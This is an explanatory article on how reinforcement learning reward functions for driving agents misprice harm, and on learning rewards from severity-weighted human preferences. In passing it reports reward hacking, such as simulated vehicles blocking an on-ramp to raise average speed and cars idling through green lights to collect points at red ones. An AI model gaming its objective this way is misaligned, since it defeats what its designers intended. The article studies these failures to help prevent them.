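# Severity-weighted human preferences for teaching reinforcement learning agents to avoid harm

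## What reward functions leave out, and why people are asked to compare behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to get as high a numerical score as it can. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and driving software. The score comes from a reward function, usually written by hand, that adds points for progress and subtracts them for damage. The agent learns about harm only from this score. If the designer forgot a harm or set its penalty too low, the agent loses few or no points for causing it, however obvious the harm would be to a person watching.

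Severity-weighted human preferences are one remedy. A designer shows people pairs of short recordings of behaviour and asks which of the two is better and why, and a learning algorithm builds the reward function from their answers. Answers based on a serious harm, such as a collision, count for more than answers based on convenience, such as a faster lap. The method grew out of a simpler one, in which people only say which recording they prefer. Designers turned to that simpler method because hand-written rewards kept going wrong.

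### A car on a track

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a racing simulation that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A car must cover as much of a randomly generated track as it can without running onto the grass, driving over potholes or hitting other cars. The agent is the program that drives the car. At every time step it receives a state, here an image of the track, and chooses an action, which sets the steering, accelerator and brake. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means changing the policy.

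After each action the reward function produces a number, the reward. To mark the drives in their experiments, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave +10 for each new patch of track and −1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb; a negative reward like the −1 is a penalty. The whole sequence of states and actions in one drive is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + R(s₃, a₃, s₄) + … up to the last step

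Here τ is the trajectory, s and a are the state and action at each step, and R is the reward function. If the −1 applies at every step on the grass, a car that reaches 30 patches and spends 12 steps on the grass ends with 300 − 12 = 288. The track changes from drive to drive, so an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average over many drives. Most algorithms also give less weight to rewards further in the future. A written reward function is one that a designer specifies in this way, including any penalties.

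Suppose a designer trained the car on those two numbers, which Kazantzidis and colleagues did not do. Hitting another car would subtract nothing from the return, so the agent would have no reason to avoid it except the delay. Driving on the grass does carry a penalty, but it is small compared with the +10, so a shortcut that spends nine steps on the grass and gains one extra patch would leave the agent a point better off. A reward function can therefore omit a harm or give it a penalty of the wrong size. A designer who notices a missing harm can add a term for it, but correcting the size of a penalty requires knowing the right number, which isn't readily available for most harms.

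### Harms that are missing and harms at the wrong size

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, include missing outcomes in a list of eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function. They quote Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in an earlier paper that leaving an outcome out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a driving reward that gives points for progress but has no term for the passenger. The resulting car could speed up and brake violently without lowering its score. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite nine publications whose driving rewards have no term for comfort.

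Reward functions can also leave out near misses, an omission that is harder to notice. A penalty that applies only on contact is zero whether a car passes a cyclist at two metres or at two centimetres, and since a detour takes time, the path that almost grazes the obstacle earns the highest return. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect on a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars without being able to sense how thick they were. With a penalty of 0.2 for each step in contact, the trained arm cleared the pillars by 9.6 mm on average. It reached its goal without a collision in 92.5 per cent of trials when the pillars had the same 3 cm radius as in training, and in 9.5 per cent when Hao widened them to 5.5 cm.

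When Hao multiplied the penalty for contact by 25 and by 50, only one or two training runs in ten learned to keep a proper distance from the pillars. A different term, which penalised closeness as well as contact, kept the success rate with the widest pillars at 89.4 per cent. Hao tested only two larger penalties on one simulated task, and a still larger one might have done better. But the results suggest that unsafe behaviour is not always caused by a penalty set too low.

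When the size of a penalty is the problem, working out how much reward would offset it makes this clear. The CARLA driving simulator appeared in 2017 with a reward function that, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so two hundredths of a millimetre of progress offset the penalty for wrecking the car. A system from 2018 subtracted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but gave a point for each km/h of speed every tenth of a second, so a car doing 60 km/h regained the 100 points in less than two tenths of a second. The same function subtracted 100 points at every time step that the car overlapped the oncoming lane, which made the penalty for one second there ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. A 2019 design for a roundabout subtracted 0.1 points every tenth of a second to discourage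 delay and 10 points for a collision, so waiting behind an obstacle for ten seconds was penalised as much as driving into it.

Probably no one intended these exchange rates. Small numbers add up over hundreds of steps, and people are bad at estimating the total in advance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists this as a common cause of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through behaviour its designer would reject. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants traffic to flow and uses average speed as a proxy. The vehicles could then raise the average by blocking the motorway on-ramp.

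Another weakness of a single collision penalty is that it is the same for every collision. Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their review that a minor bump at low speed then reduces the reward by as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers vary the penalty according to what the car hits, and others according to its speed. One formula in the review multiplies a fixed amount by the sum of 0.5 and the speed squared, which makes the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second 67 times the penalty at 1 metre per second. Such grading can rank harms sensibly, but the designer still has to decide how large the penalties should be relative to the points for progress.

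Researchers behind eight papers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen the numbers in their reward functions. All eight had followed much the same routine. They added up some terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or the terms, and trained again until the driving looked satisfactory. A designer who works this way will notice a car that circles endlessly for points, but is less likely to notice that the reward function tolerates rare crashes, because rare crashes may not occur in the runs the designer watches.

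### The 2021 audit of driving rewards

The letters to designers were part of an audit that is still the most direct evidence of how far written penalties differ from what people want. Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, made up of all those they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues closer to the car industry. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for the many details the papers omitted. Only one of the ten had described its problem in full.

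At least 13 of the 19 reward functions encouraged a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than rewarding only outcomes. A penalty on lane changes discourages the car from changing lanes even when that is the safe response to a pedestrian behaving erratically at the kerb.

The central test compares the returns that a published reward function gives to two drives, and it requires no training run. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose the crash, but seven of the nine functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way gave it the higher return. They could not test the tenth because collisions seemed to be impossible in its task.

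| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving by turn-by-turn command | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with pre-set target speeds | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
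| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The figures come from Knox and colleagues, except the one for the crash in the crowd. Their appendix gives −515.71 for that crash, but this leaves out the effect of speed on the penalty. The figure used here, −2,342, follows from their formula and fits the risk threshold they publish. They had to assume a route length for several tasks, usually 1 km, and they don't hold the racing game to real-world standards.

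In every row of the table, arriving safely has the highest return, so an agent that could be sure of arriving safely would do that rather than crash. But if even a certain crash has a higher return than staying parked, driving is the better choice for the agent no matter how likely fog, ice or its own lack of skill makes a crash.

### How much risk a reward function makes worthwhile

The crowd and intersection functions passed this test, but passing it only shows that a certain crash is worse than staying at home. A finer test asks how likely a crash has to be before staying at home wins. It takes three outcomes in order of merit: A is bad, B is middling and C is good. Utility theory, the mathematics of consistent choice, holds that at some probability p a gamble between C (with probability p) and A (otherwise) is exactly as good as having B for certain. In terms of returns:

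G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Solving for p gives:

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

In the driving example, A is the crash, B is staying parked, C is arriving safely, and p is the indifference point. Driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if the agent's chance of arriving safely is above p, and a lower one if it is below p.

Say a designer sets a safe arrival at +100, the parked car at 0 and a crash at −50. Then p = 50 / 150, or one third. Driving is worthwhile whenever more than one trip in three succeeds, and an agent that crashes on six trips out of ten should, by this reckoning, keep driving: its average is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or +10 a trip. To make such figures easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert them into distance per collision:

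km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The first term is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip completed before the crash. If p is one third and the route is 1 km long, the result is one collision per kilometre.

The same algebra can also give the penalty that matches an acceptable risk. With arrival at +100 and parking at 0, the return of a crash must be −100 × p / (1 − p), where p is the lowest probability of success at which the car should drive. That is −9,900 if 99 trips in 100 must succeed and −999,900 if 9,999 in 10,000 must. Ordinary caution on the road corresponds to penalties far outside the range designers usually use, which may be why so few of them guess right.

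Knox and colleagues obtained 1.02 km per collision for the crowd function and 0.11 km for the intersection function. They compared these figures with a rough estimate for a drunk American teenager, which they made by taking the rate of police-reported collisions among drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37, the increase in risk at a blood alcohol level at which driving is illegal. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that. A driver could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the crowd function, the strictest of the nine.

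The comparison is imperfect because police reports miss small bumps, and forty metres through a crowd is not an average stretch of American road. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so it would still be large after correcting for both.

The audit covers ten reward functions from 2017 to 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated its two tests across the field since. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards in 2024 and found that most still simply added their terms together, without prioritising safety over progress. They also looked for ways to validate a reward function and found only the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they thought were hard to carry out in a domain as complex as driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common terms in the literature but does not test their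 size.

A reader can, however, apply the test to individual newer functions by hand. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A crash that ends the trip therefore scores below staying parked, which is an improvement on the seven functions that failed in 2021. But driving still scores higher on average than staying parked if more than three in seven trips succeed. The simulation also lets a car continue after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches the goal scores +0.25, more than one that stayed parked. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for a complete route, and a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores about 49, compared with 0 for one that stays parked.

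### The car that never moves

Jaeger and colleagues chose the value of 1 deliberately. Early in training, the agent drives badly and nearly every attempt ends in a collision. If a collision outweighs any progress made before it, the best policy the agent can find is to keep the car still. It then gets no driving experience and never improves. Knox and colleagues raise this objection to their own test, and call the problem a "conservative local optimum of not moving".

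Some evidence suggests that the trap is real. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several hand-written rewards and reports that cars trained only with penalties stood still or crept along. Those rewards gave nothing for making progress, however, so this result is weak evidence about a large penalty combined with a fair reward for arriving. A more relevant reward in the same comparison, whose safety penalties dominated its other terms, produced comfortable but often overcautious driving.

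Knox and colleagues reply that the objection confuses defining the task with training the agent. The number of kilometres per collision that people will accept does not depend on how well the car currently drives, and a car that would crash should stay parked. Any help that an unskilled agent needs belongs in the training procedure. A designer can begin with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a low collision penalty and raise it in steps as the driving improves. The second method is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding temporary or auxiliary rewards to speed up learning. Because the penalty ends at its true value, the agent finishes training under the reward function the designer intended.

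This seems logically right, but it was still a proposal, and Knox and colleagues listed an experimental demonstration as future work. Jaeger and colleagues do have results. Their planner scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points more than Roach, a popular earlier system with a more elaborate reward, although it also had thirty times as much training data as earlier work. Their design deters crashes with lost reward as well as the small penalty, since a car that crashes halfway forfeits the remaining 50 points of the route. Roach's reward had a different fault. It included points for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light, and some of the cars that Jaeger and colleagues trained on it learned to sit through the green light and collect points at the next red. Despite the planner's good benchmark score, the *CaRL* reward still ranks the crash above the parked car.

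The number needed to express ordinary caution is therefore enormous, which makes the early stages of learning harder. Knox and colleagues suggest that it might be derived by expressing every outcome in money, so that deaths, fuel and delay share one unit. The risk of death could be priced using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. A passenger's fear at late braking would need a price too, perhaps from studies of what people will pay to avoid it, and each such price would take a research project to establish. The alternative is to ask people to compare behaviour instead of giving numbers.

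### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often say at once which of two drives was better, even if they have no idea how many points a collision is worth. The crash-versus-parked test relies on this, since people can prefer the parked car without assigning a number to the crash. Learning from preferences turns such judgements into training data. A person watches two short clips of trajectories, called segments, and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, predicts a reward for each state and action, and training adjusts it until the clips people picked have higher total rewards. The agent then uses the reward model in place of a written reward function.

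The link between rewards and choices is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe as standard in this kind of work, citing a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Write R₁ for the total predicted reward of the first clip and R₂ for that of the second. The probability that a person prefers the first is then:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

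P depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, P is 0.5. A gap of 1 in favour of the first clip gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula allows for people's choices to be inconsistent, and more so when the clips are close in value.

Each answer becomes a preference label, μ. It is 1 if the person prefers the first clip, 0 if the person prefers the second, and 0.5 if they seem equally good. Training then searches for the reward model that minimises the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the answers:

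L = −Σ [ μ × ln P + (1 − μ) × ln(1 − P) ]

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made, and large when it gave that choice a very low probability.

Suppose the reward model totals 2 for a clip of clean driving and 1 for a clip in which the car runs along the grass. P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the clean clip, is then 0.73. If the person picks the clean clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the next training step widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person picks the grass, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the step narrows the gap. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is the difference between P and the label, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An answer of "equally good" gives a loss of 0.81, which reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two totals are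 equal.

Comparisons appeal to designers who worry about harm because nobody has to foresee it. A person who sees a car hit a cyclist's handlebars will mark that clip down, even if nobody had thought of handlebars. Comparisons can also show how bad people consider a harm, provided they set it against progress. If people prefer a clip with no collision to one that covers ten more patches of track but includes a collision, the reward model can match their choice only by penalising the collision more than it rewards the ten patches. If people kept making that choice as the clip with the collision covered more and more track, the learned penalty would rise without anyone having to specify a number.

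Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that learning a reward function from comparisons alone typically takes a large and expensive set of answers, so they prefer to keep the written function and use preferences to correct it. Knox and colleagues point out that no one knows the true reward function for a task like driving, so there is no obvious standard for judging a learned one. They call blind trust in a learned function "particularly unacceptable" where safety is at stake. Their checks apply to both learned and written reward functions, and either kind fails if it gives a higher total reward for the crash than for the parking space.

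A plain comparison also doesn't record how severe the difference between two clips is. Suppose a person compares two pairs of clips from the obstacle track. In the first pair, both cars drive cleanly, and the car in the first clip gets a few metres further. In the second pair, both cars cover the same distance, but the car in the second clip hits another car. The person picks the first clip each time, and each answer enters the data as a 1. If the reward model still gives both clips in each pair equal totals, P is 0.5 in both cases, so both answers add 0.69 to the loss and push the totals apart with the same strength of 0.5.

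In theory, inconsistent answers could reveal how much more a collision matters than a shorter drive. If people chose the longer drive 60 per cent of the time and the collision-free drive 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would fit reward gaps of about 0.4 and 4.6, so the collision would weigh about eleven times as much. But this takes many answers to nearly identical questions, and it relies on people sometimes misjudging which drive is longer. An attentive person picks the longer drive every time, even if they think it only slightly better. The label records only the choice, so "drove slightly further" and "did not hit a car" both reach the reward model as a 1, unless someone also asks for the reason and uses it to change the label.

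## Turning the reason for a preference into a weighted label

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask people for the reason behind each preference, which they call a justification, and use it to set the label. The label is at or close to 1 if someone prefers a clip because the other one shows a harm, and closer to 0.5 if they prefer it for any other reason, such as the distance covered. The reward model trains on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss as before. *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea, but applied it to single actions instead of clips.

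### The rule for one kind of harm

The simplest version has only one kind of harm, such as driving on the grass, and the person answers up to three questions. Is the first clip safe? Is the second clip safe? If both are safe, which is better, or are they equally good?

The designer chooses two weights in advance. The severity weight, wₛ, is the label when the first clip is safe and the second is not. The default weight, w_d, is the label when both clips are safe and the person prefers the first. If the second clip is better, the label is 1 minus the corresponding weight. Both weights must be above 0.5 and at most 1, and the severity weight should be larger. For a single harm, Kazantzidis and colleagues settled on a severity weight of 1 and a default weight of 0.75.

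| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Better clip | Label | Label with weights 1 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | First, automatically | wₛ | 1 |
| No | Yes | Second, automatically | 1 − wₛ | 0 |
| No | No | Neither, automatically | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | w_d | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 1 − w_d | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equally good | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Drove slightly further" now enters the data as 0.75 and "stayed off the grass" as 1.

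The rule saves time, because people don't have to answer the third question once they have marked a clip as unsafe. But it also stops them from saying that a long drive with one wheel briefly on the kerb is better than a clip in which the car barely moves. Plain comparisons let people weigh harm against progress. Under this rule, the safe clip is always preferred, so how much driving on grass counts against progress depends on the two weights that the designer picked.

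Two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, however much worse one of them is. The clips are 20 steps long, so a car that touches the grass in the last two steps counts as no better than a car that spends all 20 steps there. If the reward model has learned a penalty for each step on the grass, it will predict a much lower return for the second car, and training on the 0.5 label will pull the two predictions closer together. Kazantzidis and colleagues recognized part of this problem, and their protocol has people skip a pair if one car is returning to the road while the other is leaving it or staying on the grass, because marking such clips as equal could train the reward model incorrectly.

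### Several kinds of harm

A car on the obstacle track can also hit potholes and other cars. The designer ranks the harms by severity and gives each a weight, with collisions weighted at least as high as potholes, potholes at least as high as grass, and grass at least as high as the default. Only the worst harm in either clip determines the weight w used in the label. The label is w when the person prefers the first clip, 1 − w when they prefer the second, and 0.5 when they see no difference.

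Kazantzidis and colleagues write this as a formula for any number of justifications, numbered from the most severe to the default. Let Jₖ be 1 if justification k applies to the pair and 0 if it does not, and let vₖ be the label that its weight would give (wₖ, 1 − wₖ or 0.5). Then:

μ = J₁v₁ + (1 − J₁)J₂v₂ + (1 − J₁)(1 − J₂)J₃v₃ + …

Each term contains a factor of (1 − J) for every more severe justification, so the term is zero if any of those applies. The default always applies, so exactly one term is nonzero.

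In one example from Kazantzidis and colleagues, the car in the left clip hits both a pothole and another car, while the car in the right clip stays safely on the road. Suppose the weights are 0.98 for a collision, 0.95 for a pothole, 0.9 for grass and 0.75 for the default. J₁ is 1 because of the collision, and the person prefers the right clip, so the first term is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. The pothole term and all later terms are multiplied by 1 − J₁, which is zero, so the label is 0.02. It would be the same if the left car had hit the other car but missed the pothole. Kazantzidis and colleagues accept this loss of detail because the person then has to name only the most severe harm. They suggest a formula combining several harms might be worth trying.

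Unlike the single-harm rule, this formula lets people rank two unsafe clips. If a car hits a pothole in one clip and another car in the other, a person can prefer the pothole clip, and the label is 0.98 in its favour. The weight comes from the worst harm in either clip, and the preference only decides which clip it favours, so someone who picked the crash by mistake would produce a label of 0.98 for the crash.

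### The size of the gap behind each weight

A label between 0.5 and 1 corresponds to a definite difference between the two predicted returns. Write d for this gap, the first clip's return minus the second's, so that the Bradley–Terry probability is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). For an answer with label w, the slope of the loss with respect to d is P − w, which is zero when P equals w. The second derivative, P(1 − P), is always positive, so there is only one minimum. Setting P = w and solving for d gives:

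d = ln(w / (1 − w))

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) contains the same derivation for language models. The fraction w / (1 − w) is the odds that a person prefers the first clip. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Bradley–Terry model starts from these odds. Each item has a positive strength, the odds between two items are the ratio of their strengths, and the reward is the logarithm of the strength.

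| Weight | Odds | Gap in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 1 | no finite odds | no finite gap |

A small change to a weight has a larger effect when the weight is near 1. Raising a weight from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 0.95 to the gap, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.75 adds only 0.69.

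With a weight of 1, every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so training has no target gap to reach. The gap grows more and more slowly, however, because the slope of the loss shrinks from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The final gap depends on when training stops, which Kazantzidis and colleagues do early to avoid overfitting, and on how freely the network can produce large rewards. A designer who sets the weight to 1 therefore doesn't know in advance how large the learned penalty will be.

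Plain preferences already use labels of 1 and 0 for everything, so a severity weight of 1 doesn't change the labels for harm. The default weight of 0.75 changes the labels for other preferences. For example, a preference for the car that drove further now has a target gap of 1.10 instead of no limit. This gives harm priority by restricting how much reward the model can assign to everything else.

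A reward model can't always fit all its labels exactly. With the weights from the example above, a clean clip should have a return 2.94 above a pothole clip, and the pothole clip 3.89 above a crash, which puts the clean clip 6.84 above the crash. But the label for the clean clip against the crash is 0.98, the same as for the pothole against the crash, and it corresponds to a gap of only 3.89. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gaps are about 2.6, 3.3 and 5.9. This puts the crash further below clean driving than the label for that pair would. The trained returns depend on the whole set of comparisons, and the table gives only the target for each comparison alone.

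### Why consistent choices give an order but no sizes

The designer has to supply the penalty sizes because people's choices may not reveal them. In the earlier example, a trip is worth +100 if the car arrives safely and 0 if it stays parked. Whether a crash is worth −50 or −9,900, people who understand the outcomes will prefer arriving to parking and parking to crashing. But with the smaller penalty, driving is worthwhile if more than one trip in three succeeds, and with the larger one, only if more than 99 in 100 do. If everyone always answers the same way, comparisons between guaranteed outcomes can't be used to distinguish the two penalties, however many are collected.

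*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. To choose well, the system needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one human judgment for each pair, so they don't show how often people would disagree.

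Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that uses only such choices can pick the most preferred of the available language models for every possible set of preferences. In their illustration, one model wins on two of three questions, with gains worth 0.2 each, and the other wins only on the medical question, with a gain worth 100, so the record of wins favours the wrong model.

Their own solution is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. They then train the reward model to match the difference between two rewards to the stated payment, minimising the squared error. The payment is the target difference, as ln(w / (1 − w)) is for a severity weight. Five people gave more than 25,000 such answers, all about hypothetical payments. The trained model predicted held-out answers with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

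With severity weights, people give the reason for each preference and the designer sets a weight for each reason. This is less work than weighting every comparison separately, but all preferences with the same reason get the same weight. For example, the label is 0.75 whether one car gets two metres further than the other or twenty.

### What the theorem proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof separates critical queries, in which at least one clip shows an unsafe state, from all other comparisons, and then compares the size of the loss's slope for each group. When the reward model is undecided and P is 0.5, the slope is 0.5 for a label of 1 and 0.25 for a label of 0.75. A preference based on harm therefore has twice as strong an effect on training,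 and they conclude that the reward model will put safety first.

The 2026 proof limits the claim about slopes to "uncertain predictions". An earlier conference version by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, omits this limit. The limit is needed because, if P is the same for both comparisons, the harm-based label has the steeper slope only while P is below 0.875. At a P of 0.95, the slope is 0.05 for the harm-based label of 1 and 0.20 for the ordinary label of 0.75. However, the ordinary label is then narrowing its gap, which also favours safety.

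Each slope describes a single comparison, so the total influence of each kind of comparison also depends on how many there are. Of the 600 queries that Kazantzidis and colleagues put to two people, 325 were critical, 103 were not, and both people skipped the remaining 172. Harm-based preferences would have strongly influenced that reward model even with equal weights. If ordinary comparisons outnumbered critical ones by ten to one, the ordinary ones could have more total influence even with a slope half as steep.

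The gaps support the theorem's conclusion better than the slopes do. A larger weight means a larger gap, so if the reward model fits its labels, avoiding one harm is worth more than one ordinary advantage. But this is much weaker than the theorem. It doesn't limit how often the agent will cause harm or rule out several ordinary advantages together outweighing a harm.

The labels do not guarantee safety even under ideal conditions. Suppose that the reward model fits every label exactly, that returns add up over a longer drive, and that the weights are 0.95 for the harm and 0.75 for ordinary advantages. The harm then lowers the return by 2.94, and each advantage raises it by 1.10. A drive with one harm and three advantages scores 3 × 1.10 − 2.94, or about 0.35 more than a drive with neither, so an agent that maximizes return would accept the harm. If the harm's weight is 0.98, it takes four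 advantages to outweigh it. Real reward models fit only approximately, so these numbers are not a forecast of what a car would do.

The test from the audit of driving rewards leads to the same conclusion about risk. Suppose the clips showed whole trips, with a safe arrival scoring 1.10 above the parked car and a crash scoring 2.94 below it. Driving and staying parked are then equally good at a success rate of 2.94 / (2.94 + 1.10), or 0.73, so driving would be worthwhile even for a car that crashes on a quarter of its trips. If the car should drive only when at least 99 trips in 100 succeed, the gap between the parked car and the crash has to be 99 times the gap between the safe arrival and the parked car, or about 109. The label weight that corresponds to a gap of this size is 0.999…, with 47 nines after the decimal point.

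A designer could also lower the default weight. With 0.51 for ordinary advantages and 0.98 for the crash, the gaps are 0.04 and 3.89, a ratio of about 97. But a label of 0.51 barely distinguishes a good drive from a poor one, and Kazantzidis and colleagues saw signs of worse driving at a default weight of 0.6. The remaining option is a severity weight of 1, which sets no finite target for the gap, so the ratio isn't fixed. In practice the gap stops growing at some finite size that nobody chose, and enough ordinary advantages could still outweigh it.

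The theorem also requires the severity weight to be larger than the default weight. It therefore does not apply to some example settings in ilkaza's *DROPJ*, the published code for the method, which combine a default weight of 1 with a weight of 0.98 for potholes and cars. With these settings, a preference for the car that drove further has no finite target, while a preference for the car that avoided a crash has a target of 3.89. Kazantzidis and colleagues chose these weights because default preferences also contained information about safety. People sometimes preferred a clip by default because the other car was heading towards an obstacle that it had not yet reached.

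### Moving the label, multiplying the loss or requiring a margin

Developers of language models face a similar problem when people grade their preferences, for example as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use the grades. For a person who prefers the first answer, with σ(d) standing for the Bradley–Terry probability at a gap of d, the losses are:

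- Moved label: −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d), with p set to, say, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65 depending on the grade
- Multiplied loss: −m × ln σ(d), with m set to 3, 2 or 1
- Margin: −ln σ(d − m), with m set to 3, 2, 1 or 0

Severity weights are moved labels set by the reason for a preference instead of its grade. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two returns apart when the current gap between them is 0, 3 or 6. A negative number means the loss pushes them back together.

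| Treatment | Gap of 0 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label of 1 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.002 | none |
| Label of 0.95 | 0.450 | −0.003 | −0.048 | 2.94 |
| Label of 0.75 | 0.250 | −0.203 | −0.248 | 1.10 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 | 1.500 | 0.142 | 0.007 | none |
| Margin of 3 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 | none |

Only moving the label gives the gap a target value. Multiplying the loss makes training push harder at every gap, but the push is always toward a larger gap and fades as the gap grows. A margin keeps the push strong until the gap exceeds the margin. After that, it behaves much like a multiplied loss, because −ln σ(d − m) is close to exp(m) × exp(−d). A margin of 3 therefore has nearly the same effect on large gaps as multiplying the loss by 20.

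The names can be confusing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 and has no margin in this sense. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes the Bradley–Terry loss for treating all pairs alike, and adapts the margin to each pair.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe their labels as "effectively behaving like an importance-weighted training objective". Importance weighting is another name for multiplying the loss, and research on it suggests that this comparison understates the benefit of their method. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the multipliers influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded with each further pass through the data if the network could classify all the training examples correctly.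 L2 regularisation, a penalty on large values inside the network, restored some of the effect, but a designer would have to tune that penalty to get the intended weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on a standard set of small photographs and found the same pattern.

The shape of the loss causes this. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) explains that if the loss shrinks exponentially for confident correct answers, training approaches the same classifier whatever the multipliers are. The loss for preferences shrinks in this way. Multipliers still have an effect where no network could fit all the examples at once. In that case, they determine the compromise between the examples, according to *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

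For preferences about harm, a multiplier therefore matters most when people's answers conflict. If the answers are consistent and the reward model is large enough to fit them all, tripling the loss for collisions mainly makes the model learn about collisions sooner. A label of 0.75 for ordinary advantages keeps its effect however long training runs, because it pushes the gap back whenever it exceeds 1.10. However, the studies of multipliers used classifiers rather than reward models, which may train only briefly. Afsharrad and colleagues made eight passes through their data, and Kaufmann and colleagues made two or three. A multiplier could still have an effect after such short training.

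*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a drawback of moved labels for language models that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Such a model can match the data accurately and still favour low-reward answers, because the labels stop it from moving further towards better ones. This is less of a concern for the car, whose controller picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Halving every reward would not change its choice, because only the ratio between the gaps matters.

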